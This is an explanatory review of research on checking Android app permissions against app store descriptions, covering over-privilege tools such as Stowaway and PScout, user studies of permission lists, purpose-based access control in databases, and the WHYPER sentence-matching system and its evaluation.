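# Inferring the permissions an app needs from its description: mobile security research and its lessons for AI agents

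## Permissions, descriptions and over-privilege on Android, 2008–2012

Research on inferring an app's permissions from its description belongs to mobile security, and most of it dates from 2013 onwards. Researchers built programs that analyse a developer's app store description, infer what access to the phone a reader could reasonably expect, and compare that with the access the app requests or uses. A barcode scanner, for example, needs the camera but has no obvious need for its owner's location. A program that detected such mismatches across a whole store could warn users or the store's staff. The idea appealed because Android, Google's operating system for phones, left users to judge an app's permissions when they installed it, and by 2012 there was measured evidence that few of them could do so.

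### The list at installation

The first version of Android came out in September 2008. By default, an Android app can open only its own files. To reach the camera, the address book or the network, it must hold a permission, a named right such as READ_CONTACTS. The developer declares all of an app's permissions in its manifest, a file included in the app, and the system checks for the right permission whenever the app tries to use a protected resource. Android 2.2, released in May 2010, defined 134 permissions. Some covered minor nuisances, such as changing the wallpaper. Others, which Google classed as dangerous, covered private data and anything that cost money. In practice, only software that came with the phone could hold the most powerful permissions.

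*Android Permissions* (Felt, Ha and colleagues, 2012) described how users encountered this list. In Google's store, then called the Android Market, an app's first page showed its description, reviews, screenshots and a Download button. Pressing the button opened a second page that listed the permissions, where the user could accept them all or cancel. Users could not, for example, grant access to the camera but refuse access to the address book. Android only began asking for permissions while an app was running in 2015. *A Look at SmartPhone Permission Models* (Au, Zhou and colleagues, 2011) compared six phone systems and rated Android high for the information it gave users, medium for the control it gave them and low for the effort it required, though Au, Zhou and colleagues thought it debatable whether so much information helped users or confused them.

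Apple reviewed apps before they entered its store. In August 2009 it described the process to the US Federal Communications Commission, which had asked why Google's telephone app was missing from the iPhone, and *40 staffers. 2 reviews. 8,500 iPhone apps per week* (Elmer-DeWitt, 2009) reported the answer. Forty full-time reviewers handled 8,500 new apps and updates a week, and at least two people checked each one for problems including privacy violations, bugs and material unfit for children. One journalist calculated that this left each reviewer about six minutes per app. Users had little say in what apps could access. As of 2011, the iPhone showed a permission prompt only for location, the first time an app tried to read it.

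*WHYPER*, the 2013 paper by Pandita, Xiao and colleagues that began the line of work on descriptions, contrasted Apple and Google by who decided whether an app's access suited its description. An Apple employee could read the description and judge this. Google scanned published apps for malware with a system named Bouncer, but it did not compare access with descriptions before publication and relied on users to do so.

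### Least privilege and the permission map

*PScout* (Au, Zhou and colleagues, 2012) pointed out that manual review may keep malicious apps out but does not contain a benign app that an attacker has taken over. The remedy is least privilege, one of eight design principles that Saltzer and Schroeder listed in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975). Every program and every user, they wrote, should work with "the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job". This limits the damage from an accident or error, reduces interference between privileged programs, and leaves fewer programs to audit when someone misuses a privilege.

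An app is over-privileged if it holds more permissions than it needs. On Android, over-privilege does harm even when nobody attacks the app. Felt, Chin and colleagues argued in *Android Permissions Demystified* (2011) that every unnecessary permission listed on the installation page trains users to accept the page without thinking.

To find out how common over-privilege was, Felt's group needed a list of the permissions required by each function in Android's application programming interface (API), the set of functions through which apps use the phone. No complete list existed. The permission checks were scattered through the system's code with no central policy, and the documentation for Android 2.2 gave requirements for only 78 functions, so the group built the list by experiment.

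"Android Permissions Demystified" (2011) mapped Android's functions to the permissions they require, using a copy of Android modified to log every permission check. The test generator Randoop called functions with whatever values it had, then tried the results as inputs to other functions. It reached 60% of the API but failed on functions that needed a particular object or had to follow another function in a fixed order. The researchers then wrote their own generator, whose tests a person could correct, and coverage rose to 85%. Finally, they ran the tests for each protected function with and without the permission, and counted the permission as required if the call failed without it and succeeded with it. The finished map contained 1,259 protected functions and disagreed with the official documentation on 6 of the 78 functions whose permissions were documented.

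Stowaway, the tool they built on the map, disassembles a compiled app, finds its API calls, and looks up the permissions each one requires. Together, these are the most permissions the code could need, so any others in the manifest are surplus. Apps that use reflection were harder to analyze because they assemble the names of the functions they call while running. Reflection appeared in 61% of the apps, and in 12% Stowaway could not determine which functions were being called.

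Stowaway flagged 323 of 900 apps from October 2010 (36%) as over-privileged. Excluding apps whose use of reflection it could not analyze lowered the figure to 33%, and correcting for false alarms lowered it to about 30%. The correction is rough because it comes from a manual check of 40 apps, in which one of Stowaway's 18 flags was wrong. Of the over-privileged apps, 56% had one unnecessary permission and only 6% had more than four.

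Much of this over-privilege looks like honest confusion. Of the apps that requested the camera permission without needing it, 81% took pictures by opening the phone's own camera app, which holds the permission itself. Developers also requested similarly named permissions together, copied wrong advice from message boards, and left in permissions they had used for testing. Felt and colleagues concluded that developers were trying to follow least privilege but were hindered by poor documentation. In a 2011 comparison, Au and colleagues gave a less charitable explanation that fits the same numbers. A missing permission breaks the app in front of the developer, while a surplus one causes no problem the developer can see. Android's update rule also encouraged developers to request extra permissions, because an update that added a permission could not install automatically.

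Stowaway's map fitted only Android 2.2, because its hand-made inputs would have had to be redone for every new version. PScout works from Android's source code. It finds every permission check and traces the code backwards to each API function that could lead there. It ran without modification on four versions, from 2.2 to 4.0, and found more than 17,000 links between functions and permissions. PScout lists a permission if any execution of the function might require it, so it tends to overstate what apps need, and a study that relies on it will tend to find less over-privilege. The three known cases in which Stowaway wrongly reported a permission as surplus all came from gaps in its map. Researchers adopted PScout's mappings widely, and the University of Toronto, where it was developed, counted more than 60,000 downloads.

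Neither map can settle the question in Saltzer and Schroeder's definition, though, because both equate an app's job with what its code does. An app that copies its user's address book to a stranger's server needs READ_CONTACTS to do so, and Stowaway would not flag it as over-privileged. Judging whether the job requires copying the address book takes knowledge of what the job is, and the description was the only statement of the job that came with every app in the store.

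### What users made of the list

Android's design assumed that users would know which permissions an app requested. Felt and colleagues tested this in the autumn of 2011. They surveyed 308 Android users recruited through advertisements inside apps, and 17.5% said they had looked at the permissions the last time they installed an app. People tend to overstate such habits, so the researchers also had 25 users in a coffee shop install a coupon app on their own phones, without telling them the study was about security. Of the 24 they could count, four looked at the permissions, ten knew the list was there but ignored it, and ten (42%) did not know it existed.

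Understanding was worse. Each survey respondent answered three questions about what particular permissions allowed, and 8 of 302, about 3%, got all three right. The marking was strict, since an answer counted only if it included every correct option and no wrong one, and about half of all answers were at least partly correct. But understanding was also poor in the interviews. Participants correctly explained an average of 39% of the permissions of an app they already used. Only nine of the 25 knew whether that app could send text messages without their knowledge, which is no better than guessing.

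The wording was partly to blame. The permission to place calls appeared under the heading "Services that cost you money", and 32% of respondents thought it let the app charge their credit card, nearly as many as the 35% who thought it let the app make calls. A harder problem was that the list showed only the permissions an app had. To conclude that an app could not send texts, a user had to know that a separate permission for texts existed, and there were more than a hundred permissions. Users at the installation page also had no sense of which requests were normal. In *Mining Permission Request Patterns from Android and Facebook Applications*, Frank, Dong and colleagues (2012) counted requests in 188,389 Android apps and found that about 18% requested precise location and 6% requested contacts.

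Five of the 25 interviewees knew about permissions and understood them fairly well. Felt and colleagues hoped such people might warn other users through reviews, which 71% of survey respondents said they had consulted. They also suggested giving developers space on the page to justify each permission. Later tools searched for that justification in the text developers had already written.

### Four sets and a barcode scanner

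"The permissions an app needs" can mean the permissions its description mentions, those it declares in its manifest, those its code uses, or those its users expect. Later studies differ in which of these they compare, so the four sets need to be distinguished.

A hypothetical barcode scanner has the description "Scan any barcode and share what you find with your friends." Its manifest lists the camera, the contacts and the precise location. (The example omits internet access, which about 70% of the apps in the count by Frank and colleagues requested.) The scanning code uses the camera. The share button opens the phone's own email app, which looks up the addressee itself, so the scanner's code never reads the contacts. The location goes to an advertising library, a ready-made component the developer included to earn money from ads.

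| Resource | Description mentions it | App declares it | Code uses it | Users expect it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camera | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Contacts | Depends on the reading of "share" | Yes | No | Some might |
| Location | No | Yes | Yes, in the advertising library | Probably not |

The manifest requests the contacts permission, but the code never uses it. Stowaway counts this as over-privilege, and it is probably the same mistake that developers made with the camera. Whether the description also fails to explain the permission is a matter of interpretation. Pandita and colleagues take a sentence about sharing with friends by email and text message to indicate a need for contacts. By that standard, the scanner's description justifies the permission, so a tool that compares the description with the manifest would not flag the over-privilege that Stowaway detects.

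Location is the opposite case. The code uses it and the manifest declares it, so Stowaway has nothing to report, and the mismatch appears only when the permission is compared with the description. *Checking App Behavior Against App Descriptions* (Gorla, Tavecchia and colleagues, 2014) used Felt's map to pick out the API calls that mattered. It reports a real app of this kind, a guide to London restaurants that sent the phone's identifier, number and location to an advertising service the description did not mention.

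A text can also mention more than the manifest declares, which is usually innocent: delete READ_CONTACTS from the scanner and sharing still works.

Users' expectations are the hardest of the four sets to determine because they can't be read off the app. Researchers asked people in later studies, but the early tools used the description as an imperfect substitute. Someone who has owned another scanner expects the app to use the camera whether or not the description mentions it, and Pandita and colleagues conceded that developers are unlikely to write about low-level matters such as vibration or network state. None of the four sets records why an app reads something, either. The scanner might use location to find a nearby shop with a lower price, but its manifest entry would be the same if it used location for another purpose. By then, database researchers had begun to include the purpose in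 access rules.

### Precision, recall and the meaning of a positive

Studies that automate these comparisons report their success as precision and recall. Suppose human readers judge that 20 of 400 sentences from app descriptions indicate a need to access contacts. A tool picks out 16 sentences, and 12 of those are among the 20. Its precision, the share of its picks that are right, is 12 of 16, or 75%. Its recall, the share of the true cases it found, is 12 of 20, or 60%. Its accuracy, the share of all 400 sentences it sorted correctly, is 97%, but this means little because a tool that picked nothing would score 95%.

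A false positive does a different kind of harm in WHYPER than in CHABADA, the tool that Gorla and colleagues built. WHYPER identifies sentences that explain a permission, so when it wrongly accepts one, an unexplained permission passes as explained. Pandita and colleagues regard such errors as particularly undesirable for that reason. CHABADA flags apps whose behaviour looks suspect, and a false positive there means that somebody spends a few minutes inspecting an innocent app.

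Stowaway flags permissions that an app requests but does not need. Its reported "false positive rate" of 7% is the share of these warnings that were wrong, 3 out of 42. Statisticians would normally use that term for the share of needed permissions that the tool wrongly flags. The Stowaway figure instead corresponds to a precision of 93%. Felt and colleagues did not measure recall, so how much over-privilege the tool missed is unknown.

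## Purpose as a condition of access in databases and privacy policies, 2002–2014

An ordinary access rule specifies a person or program, an action, and the data the action applies to. With such rules a company can let its accounts clerks read customers' addresses and keep everyone else out. It cannot let a clerk read an address to send a bill but forbid the same clerk to read it to send a catalogue, because the person, action and data are the same in both cases. Dividing the staff into finer roles helps only where each role has one reason to read the data. Jafari, Safavi-Naini and Sheppard (2009), in *Enforcing Purpose of Use via Workflows*, give the example of a physician who opens a patient's file to treat the patient and later again for a research project.

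Companies' privacy promises state the reasons for using information. *Purpose Based Access Control for Privacy Protection in Relational Database Systems* (Byun, Bertino and Li, 2004) quotes a typical promise, to use customers' information for billing and for resolving problems with the service, and notes that it does not state who may read the information. From 2002, researchers tried to make purpose, the reason for an access, part of the access rule. Attaching purposes to data turned out to be fairly easy, but finding out the purpose of a particular access was much harder.

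### Databases that store purposes with the data

*Hippocratic Databases* (Agrawal, Kiernan and colleagues, 2002), a paper from IBM, proposed making databases responsible for the privacy of the information they hold. The name refers to the Hippocratic Oath, in which physicians promise confidentiality. The paper drew ten principles from existing privacy laws and guidelines, several of which concern purpose. The database should store, with each piece of personal information, the purposes for which the organisation collected it and to which its owner consented. It should run only queries consistent with those purposes, and delete the information once it has served them. Under the principle of limited collection, organisations should collect no more than the purposes require, which is least privilege applied to data.

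"Hippocratic Databases" (2002) uses the example of an online bookseller called Mississippi. One customer, Alice, agrees only to the purpose "purchase". Bob also agrees to registration and book recommendations. Each record lists the purposes its owner accepted, and a separate table lists who may read which columns for which purpose. Employees and programs attach a purpose to every query. The database first checks that the sender may query for that purpose and that the query uses only the columns listed for it. It then returns only the records whose owners accepted the purpose, so a query for recommendations returns Bob's records but not Alice's.

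Mallory, an unscrupulous customer service employee, labels a query "purchase" and asks for credit card numbers. The database rejects it because only the charging program may read that column. Mallory then asks for the email addresses of all registered customers, and this query passes both checks because customer service needs those addresses to answer questions about orders. The only remaining defence is a detector that compares each query with past ones. It would flag this query because customer service normally looks only at unfulfilled orders and reads fewer than 1,000 records a day, but a patient thief could stay within both patterns. Agrawal and colleagues presented the design as a sketch to start discussion.

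"Hippocratic Databases" (2002) also notes that it is hard to compute the minimum data a purpose requires. One could check the queries for each purpose to find columns that none of them reads, much as Stowaway later checked Android apps for permissions that their code never used. But whether a purpose requires a piece of data can depend on the person. For example, a lender may need to know an applicant's assets only if the applicant's salary is below some threshold.

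### The purpose tree and the compliance test

Mississippi's purposes form a flat list, in which permission for marketing does not affect whether marketing by email is permitted. Byun and colleagues arranged purposes in a tree, where each purpose is a special case of the one above it. Their example tree has General-Purpose at the root and Admin, Purchase, Shipping and Marketing beneath it. Marketing divides into direct and third-party marketing, and the tree extends down to purposes as specific as special offers by email. Byun and Li (2008) published the journal version under the same title.

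Each item of data carries a label, its intended purpose, which is a pair of sets ⟨AIP, PIP⟩. AIP holds the allowed intended purposes and PIP the prohibited ones. Each query has an access purpose, AP, which is one node of the tree. The test first expands both sets:

- AIP* contains every purpose in AIP and all its descendants.
- PIP* contains every purpose in PIP, all its descendants and all its ancestors.

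The access complies if and only if AP is in AIP* and AP is not in PIP*. A prohibition therefore always beats a permission.

Suppose a shop uses a smaller tree. The root, General, has two branches, Billing and Marketing, and Marketing divides into Own offers and Partner offers. A customer lets the shop use her address for anything except partners' offers, so the address is labelled ⟨{General}, {Partner offers}⟩. AIP* is the whole tree, since everything descends from General. PIP* contains Partner offers and its ancestors, Marketing and General. If a clerk requests the address for Billing, the clerk gets it because Billing is in AIP* and not in PIP*. The results for the other purposes are as follows.

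| Access purpose | In AIP* | In PIP* | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Billing | Yes | No | Allowed |
| Own offers | Yes | No | Allowed |
| Partner offers | Yes | Yes | Refused |
| Marketing | Yes | Yes | Refused |
| General | Yes | Yes | Refused |

The system refuses a query labelled only "Marketing", even though the customer accepted one kind of marketing, because the query could be for partners' offers. The clerk can get the address by naming a more specific purpose. A customer who wanted bills but no marketing would have the label ⟨{General}, {Marketing}⟩, which blocks everything except Billing. The system treats a query with no stated purpose as General, so any prohibition on an item blocks such a query.

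Byun and colleagues enforced the test by rewriting queries. They added a purpose clause to SQL, the standard database query language, as in `SELECT name, phone FROM customer FOR Marketing`. A company can label a whole table, a column, a row or a single value. If the label covers a table or column, the system checks it once and rejects a query that fails. If labels vary from customer to customer, the system adds the test to the query's conditions, and the database leaves out each row that fails. The system has to test the columns a query filters on as well as those it returns. Otherwise a user could request the names of all customers with incomes above 100,000 for third-party marketing, and learn about their incomes from a list that contained only names.

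The test is fast because each purpose is one bit in a binary number, and a check takes two operations on such numbers. The researchers timed it on synthetic tables, using queries they had rewritten by hand, and found that a tree of 14 purposes was about as fast as a tree of five. Labelling every value slowed queries on large tables, since a million rows need at least a million checks, but indexes computed in advance removed most of the extra time.

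### Where the purpose of an access comes from

The compliance test is exact, but somebody has to supply the purpose it checks. The simplest way is for the user to declare it with each query, as the 2004 design assumed. Byun and colleagues conceded that privacy then depends entirely on the users' honesty. A dishonest user can also type `FOR Billing`. People still associate the method with declaration. For example, *Intent-Governed Tool Authorization for AI Agents* (Zhu and Wang, 2026), which derives short-lived certificates for AI agents from the user's request, lists "declared purpose" as the basis of purpose-based control.

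A company can instead register a purpose for each program. Software that only prints shipping labels reads addresses for shipping, no matter who runs it. This method fails when a program does several jobs, as a barcode scanner with an advertising library does.

*Purpose Based Access Control of Complex Data for Privacy Protection* (Byun, Bertino and Li, 2005) still has users declare a purpose, but checks it against their role. In its example, a company wants only part of its email marketing team to use customer data for service updates. An administrator records what kind of work each member does and lets those who do the right kind claim that purpose between 9 am and 5 pm. *A conditional purpose-based access control model with dynamic roles* (Kabir, Wang and Bertino, 2011) also uses attributes of the user and the situation to verify purposes. Such checks stop a driver who claims to be doing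 marketing, but not a person who is entitled to claim two purposes and names the wrong one, as the physician could.

A system might also infer the purpose from what the person is doing. Byun's group had suggested a modest version of this in 2004. If someone in the shipping department opens an address in a particular program during business hours, the system can reasonably infer that the purpose is shipping. The inference would be wrong if the employee were looking up a neighbour.

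Jafari and colleagues went further and took the purpose of an access from the larger piece of work it belongs to. Alice reads people's incomes for tax purposes if she is calculating tax returns, and for marketing if she is searching for new customers. They model this work as a workflow, a set of tasks in a particular order that leads to a goal, such as reception, examination and prescription in a clinic. A policy officer designs the workflows and assigns each one a purpose. To access a file, an employee has to ask to start a workflow with named people and files. The software lists every access the workflow might make and checks each against the policy. If any would break it, the workflow does not start, even though that access might never have happened.

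This approach distinguishes a medical test done for treatment from the same test done for research, which roles cannot do. It also constrains later actions, because a workflow that withdraws money for books has to go on to buy books. Jafari and colleagues noted a case that their model did not yet handle. A customer who gives a bookshop her address for deliveries means the delivery of her own book, but earlier models could express only deliveries in general. The approach also requires all use of data to run through workflows designed in advance, and a person still decides what each workflow is for. Later researchers on mobile apps had no policy officer to ask, so they tried to infer purposes from an app's code and screens.

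### An action as part of a plan

In the thesis *Modelling and Enforcing Purpose in Privacy Policies* (2013), Jafari criticised the literature for mostly treating purposes as "opaque labels". Jafari, Safavi-Naini and colleagues followed it with *A Framework for Expressing and Enforcing Purpose-Based Privacy Policies* (2014). Tschantz, Datta and Wing had made the same criticism in *Formalizing and Enforcing Purpose Restrictions in Privacy Policies* (2012), noting that earlier methods assumed somebody had already labelled each action with its purpose, and offered only intuition to guide the labelling. They proposed that an action is for a purpose if and only if it is part of a plan for achieving that purpose as well as possible.

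Their example is a hospital physician who also owns a private practice that extracts information from X-rays with a new technique. He X-rays a patient and sends the medical record to his own practice. He claims he did it to reach a diagnosis, which the law allows, but he also stood to profit. Whether the transfer was for treatment depends partly on the order of events, since a record sent before the X-ray would have been useless to the practice. It also depends on whether the transfer contributed to the diagnosis. If the X-ray already showed the problem plainly, he could have reached the same diagnosis without the transfer.

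To decide whether the transfer was for diagnosis, Tschantz and colleagues ask whether that purpose would have been served less well if the physician had dropped the transfer and left his other actions unchanged. Requiring the transfer to be necessary would be too strict. If either a specialist or an MRI scan would have settled the diagnosis, then neither was necessary, yet whichever the physician chose was for diagnosis. The researchers also count a test that finds nothing as being for diagnosis if it had some chance of success.

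To make this exact, they use the Markov decision process, a standard model of choice under uncertainty. It has a set of states, a set of actions, a function t that gives the probability of each next state after an action, a reward function r, and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. Each purpose has its own reward function, which assigns a number to how well an action in a given state serves it. A strategy σ picks one action for every state, and its value from state s is

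V(σ, s) = r(s, σ(s)) + γ · Σ t(s, σ(s))(s′) · V(σ, s′)

where the sum runs over the possible next states s′. The value is the reward now plus the discounted value to be expected afterwards. A strategy is optimal if no other has a higher value from any state, and someone who adopts an optimal strategy for a purpose is planning for that purpose.

With invented numbers and a discount factor γ of 0.9, the physician can diagnose at once, which is worth 6, or send the record to his practice and make a better diagnosis one step later, which is worth 10. Sending has a value of 0.9 × 10 = 9, so it belongs to the optimal plan for treatment. If the practice's technique adds nothing, the later diagnosis is worth only 6 and sending has a value of 5.4, so no optimal plan for treatment includes it. Sending the record to his practice is also not optimal if a rival clinic would have produced a diagnosis worth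 12, because sending it there has a value of 0.9 × 12 = 10.8.

Discounting rules out pointless actions only if they delay a reward. A pointless action taken after the last reward, such as forwarding the record when the diagnosis is complete, could still count as optimal, so Tschantz and colleagues added a stricter definition of "optimal" that also excludes redundant actions.

The definition is demanding. In the rival clinic example, a physician who honestly but wrongly believed his own practice was the best would fail the test unless the auditor's model included his mistake. The method also assumes that people plan rationally, and it requires someone to supply the numbers for the model.

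### Auditing a plan nobody can see

An auditor has to infer the purpose from a log of actions. The auditor uses the model to construct every behaviour the policy allows, and compares these with every behaviour that could have produced the log. If the two sets have nothing in common, the physician broke the rule. An overlap does not prove that the physician followed it, because a physician interested only in profit might have done the same things. Tschantz, Datta and Wing (2011) concluded in *On the Semantics of Purpose Requirements in Privacy Policies*, an earlier report on the same work, that an auditor can sometimes rule out a purpose but can never be sure of one.

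What an auditor can prove by ruling out a purpose depends on the form of the rule. HIPAA, the US law on medical privacy, lets health care providers use a patient's information without authorization only for listed purposes such as treatment and billing, so an auditor who rules out all of them has proved a violation. Yahoo's email policy at the time promised not to use the content of messages for marketing. Under such a rule, ruling out marketing shows that the company complied, but a log consistent with marketing does not prove a violation, because the same actions might have had another purpose.

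Most people also act for several purposes at once. A physician who wants both a good diagnosis and the fee may choose a plan that is optimal for neither alone. The 2011 report analyzes some of these cases but offers no general solution, citing the limits of knowledge about human planning. *Purpose Restrictions on Information Use* (Tschantz, Datta and Wing, 2013) extends the account from actions to uses of information, with a decision model that represents information explicitly.

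Tschantz and colleagues also surveyed people to see whether their planning definition of "purpose" matched the word's ordinary meaning better than an older one, under which an action is for a purpose if it actually furthers that purpose. The two definitions can differ on a failed medical test, which does not further a diagnosis but was part of a plan to reach one. The participants' answers matched the planning definition much more closely. This supports the definition but leaves open whether an auditor could apply it in a working hospital. They had implemented their algorithm, but thought audit tools for organisations with complex policies needed further work.

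### Access rules in requirements documents

All these systems need somebody to write the rules. Organisations often have them already, in the documents that specify what a piece of software should do. *Relation Extraction for Inferring Access Control Rules from Natural Language Artifacts* (Slankas, Xiao and colleagues, 2014) presents ACRE, a tool that extracts such rules from these documents. From the sentence "a nurse can order a lab procedure for a patient", ACRE produces one rule that lets the nurse create a lab procedure and another that lets the nurse read the patient's data. Xiao also co-wrote the WHYPER paper.

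ACRE first parses each sentence into a graph of the grammatical links between its words. A classifier then compares the sentence with others that people have labelled to determine whether it contains an access rule. To extract the rule, ACRE starts with a few simple subject-verb-object patterns, with verbs such as "create" and "view". It collects the nouns that often appear as subject and object, finds other sentences in which those nouns occur together, and treats the grammatical path between them as a new pattern. It uses the new patterns to find more nouns, and repeats the process until it finds nothing new. A second classifier removes unlikely patterns during this process.

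The researchers tested ACRE on 2,477 sentences from documents about health care, university courses and conference management. A classifier trained on other documents identified sentences containing access rules with 81% precision and 65% recall. Extracting the rules was harder, with an average precision of 76% and recall of 49%. Recall reached 75% on simplified use cases that kept mentioning the same actors and records. It was only 18% on a collection of sentences from 19 sources, which had little such repetition, but rose to 70% when the researchers gave ACRE a starting list of actors and resources.

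ACRE assumes that each rule fits in one sentence, but rules often do not. In 17.3% of the rules, the sentence did not identify who was acting. ACRE also ignores conditions, and its format records a subject, an action, a resource and a negation but not a purpose. If a document allowed clerks to read addresses only for billing, ACRE would at best produce a rule in the older three-part form, allowing clerks to read addresses.

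App descriptions are even harder to extract rules from. People write requirements so that a programmer will know who may do what, and 47% of the sentences in Slankas's documents contained a rule, whereas developers write app descriptions to attract users. "Scan any barcode" has no subject, and Slankas and colleagues expected ACRE to do worse on user manuals for that reason. An app store also holds short texts by many authors, so it resembles the collection from 19 sources more than a single long specification.

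The documents ACRE analyzes differ from app descriptions most in what an omission means. ACRE treats any access the documents do not grant as forbidden, which is a sensible default when they are meant to list everyone's rights. But a developer may leave location out of an app description because it seemed too obvious or too dull to mention, or because they did not want anyone to ask about it.

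## WHYPER: finding the sentences that justify a permission, 2013

WHYPER takes an app's description and a permission, and returns any sentences it finds that indicate why the app needs that permission. Pandita and colleagues called these permission sentences. WHYPER does not extract access rules, because app descriptions seldom state them.

Tools that analyse code could not tell whether an app's description justified a permission. In the poster *Improving Mobile Application Security via Bridging User Expectations and Application Behaviors* (2014), the WHYPER team of Yang, Xiao and three colleagues noted that an analysis that ignores user expectations may report every privacy-sensitive operation as malicious. Researchers later called the match between an app's description and its permissions "description-to-permission fidelity", and the review *Android Security using NLP Techniques* (2021)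 credits WHYPER as the first study of it.

### The honest developer

Pandita and colleagues imagined WHYPER running between the app store and the user. The store could highlight the sentence that explains each permission and show a warning where no sentence does. It could also require developers to explain the permissions of new apps, and email the developers of existing ones. The researchers designed WHYPER for a person to read the warning and decide what to make of it.

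WHYPER assumes that the developer does not lie. It is mainly for fairly benign apps that take more private data than their users would expect. It can also expose malware whose developer adds an extra permission, such as the one for sending texts to premium-rate numbers, and leaves it out of the description. A developer who invents a feature to explain the permission will get past it. Pandita and colleagues replied that an invented feature should look out of place to anyone who reads the description before installing, as texting would in a wallpaper app. They added that a false written claim gives the store grounds to remove the app and possibly gives prosecutors a case.

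Neither reply helps against a developer who tells only part of the truth. A voice-notes app needs the microphone, and its description will say so, but the same permission lets the app eavesdrop. *User Expectations in Mobile App Security* (Xie, 2016) presents a malicious app with a button that sends a text message. The app also sends texts on its own, either at night when the phone's signal strength changes or when the user opens it more than twelve hours after the last text. If the description truthfully mentioned only the button, WHYPER would still find the texting permission justified.

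Some developers pad their descriptions with lists of keywords so that their apps turn up in more searches. A list alone should not count as justification for a permission, because WHYPER accepts a word like "calendar" only if the sentence applies a suitable action to it.

WHYPER's result does not depend on how an app implements a feature. An app can let its user pick a contact by opening the phone's own address book, which requires no permission, or by reading the address book directly, which requires one. The description might be the same in both cases. WHYPER tests only whether the advertised feature could need the permission, and Pandita and colleagues left it to tools such as Stowaway to check whether the code does.

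### From sentence to logical tree

The paper follows one sentence from a yoga app through the whole process: "Also you can share the yoga exercise to your friends via Email and SMS." The sentence doesn't mention contacts or an address book, but Pandita and colleagues read it as an indirect reference to READ_CONTACTS, presumably because the app would need the friends' addresses.

WHYPER first splits the description into sentences. Full stops are an unreliable guide because they also appear in decimal numbers, ellipses and abbreviations such as "Dr.", and developers often write bulleted feature lists without them. WHYPER recognises decimals by their pattern and looks up abbreviations in a table. It treats dashes, bullets and ornamental symbols as sentence breaks, and splits a list into separate sentences if at least one item is longer than five words. It also joins the words of a name, such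 as "Pandora internet radio", into a single unit so that the later stages have less to parse. The yoga sentence has one full stop and no list, so it needs no splitting.

The Stanford Parser, a widely used grammar analysis program, then labels each word's part of speech and the links between words. In the yoga sentence, it marks "share" as the verb, "you" as its subject and "yoga exercise" as its object. It attaches "friends" through "to" and "Email" through "via", marks "your" as the possessor of "friends", and joins "Email" to "SMS" through "and".

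WHYPER uses these links to build a tree that amounts to an expression in first-order logic, which describes things and the relations between them. For each type of grammatical link, the researchers wrote a template that turns the link into a relation between the things it connects. Things are the leaves of the tree, and relations, which include both actions and connecting words, are the points where its branches fork. Read from left to right, the yoga tree is "you, share, yoga exercise, to, you, owned, friends, via, email, and, SMS". It omits "also" and "can", and the template for possessives inserts "owned" in place of "your".

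WHYPER's tree separates things from actions, which a keyword search cannot do. In "displays user contacts", "contacts" is a thing and appears as a leaf. In "contact me", "contact" is an action and appears at a fork, so WHYPER does not treat it as a reference to the address book.

### A vocabulary from programmers' documentation

WHYPER also needs a list of the things and actions that belong to each permission. Pandita and colleagues took these from Android's developer documentation. They reasoned that phones had little memory and computing power, so most apps were thin clients, programs that leave most of the work to something else. The functions in the documentation should then cover most of what apps do. The approach also depends on developers advertising their apps in the words used for those functions, an assumption that caused trouble later.

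WHYPER uses a semantic graph to represent the resources a permission protects and the actions that apply to them. For READ_CONTACTS, the researchers used PScout, the University of Toronto's permission map, to find the part of the API that the permission protects, a class named `ContactsContract.Contacts`. They took the main resource, "contacts" or "address book", from the class name, and subordinate resources from the class's variables. For example, one variable is named `email` and its type shows that it holds an email address, so "email" became a subordinate resource under "contacts". The class's operations, such as insert, update and delete, became the actions that apply to contacts. They repeated this for each subordinate resource. In the finished graph, number, email, location, birthday and anniversary come under contacts, and each has its own actions, such as "send" for email.

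It is not clear how much of this a computer did. Pandita and colleagues wrote in their introduction that software can generate the graph for some permissions, but their detailed account described a systematic method that could "be potentially automated". In *Enhancing the Description-to-Behavior Fidelity in Android Apps with Privacy Policy* (2018), Yu, Luo and colleagues wrote that WHYPER's model came from manual analysis.

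### Matching the tree to the graph

The matching algorithm takes the tree for one sentence and the graph for one permission, and answers yes or no.

1. Find a leaf that contains the name of the permission's main resource or a synonym.
2. Climb from that leaf towards the root, and compare the relations above and beside the path with the resource's list of actions. If one of them matches, the answer is yes.
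3. If none does, repeat both steps for each subordinate resource.

Subordinate resources can have subordinates of their own, but WHYPER follows them only one level down, to limit how many sentences it wrongly accepts. It finds synonyms using WordNet, a large electronic dictionary that groups words by meaning.

No leaf in the yoga tree contains "contacts" or a synonym, so WHYPER searches for the subordinate resources next and finds a leaf for "email". From that leaf it climbs past "and", "via" and "to" and reaches "share". The list of actions for email includes "send", and WordNet's similarity score for "send" and "share" is high enough for WHYPER to treat them as a match. WHYPER therefore marks the yoga sentence as a permission sentence for READ_CONTACTS.

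The same steps would accept sentences that don't justify the permission. "Send us an email with your suggestions" also combines "send" with "email", but emailing the developer doesn't require access to the user's contacts. The printed algorithm also has no step for negation, so it would apparently count "We never send your email address to anyone" as a reason to read the contacts. Pandita and colleagues do not discuss such cases. They may have been rare in practice, since WHYPER wrongly accepted only 18 sentences for contacts in the test.

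### The test on 581 apps

Pandita and colleagues started from a January 2012 snapshot of Google's store, which held the 500 most popular free apps in each category, 16,001 in all. Of these, 2,327 requested READ_CONTACTS, READ_CALENDAR or RECORD_AUDIO (microphone access). The researchers picked these three permissions because users understand what they protect and developers ought to explain them, which makes them favourable cases for WHYPER. They drew 200 apps at random for each permission and dropped those without an English description, leaving 581 descriptions with 9,953 sentences in total.

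Three of the paper's authors marked the sentences by hand, with at least two people reading each one. They discussed their answers and counted a sentence as a permission sentence if at least two of them agreed. The paper does not report how often they disagreed at first. They found 763 permission sentences, about one in thirteen.

In the results below, a positive is a sentence that WHYPER accepted as explaining the permission.

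| Permission | Descriptions | Sentences | Permission sentences | Accepted by WHYPER | Of these, correct | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| READ_CONTACTS | 190 | 3,379 | 235 | 204 | 186 | 91.2% | 79.1% |
| READ_CALENDAR | 191 | 2,752 | 283 | 288 | 241 | 83.7% | 85.2% |
| RECORD_AUDIO | 200 | 3,822 | 245 | 259 | 195 | 75.3% | 79.6% |
| All three | 581 | 9,953 | 763 | 751 | 622 | 82.8% | 81.5% |

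Precision varied much more than recall. For contacts, about one accepted sentence in eleven was wrong, and for the microphone one in four.

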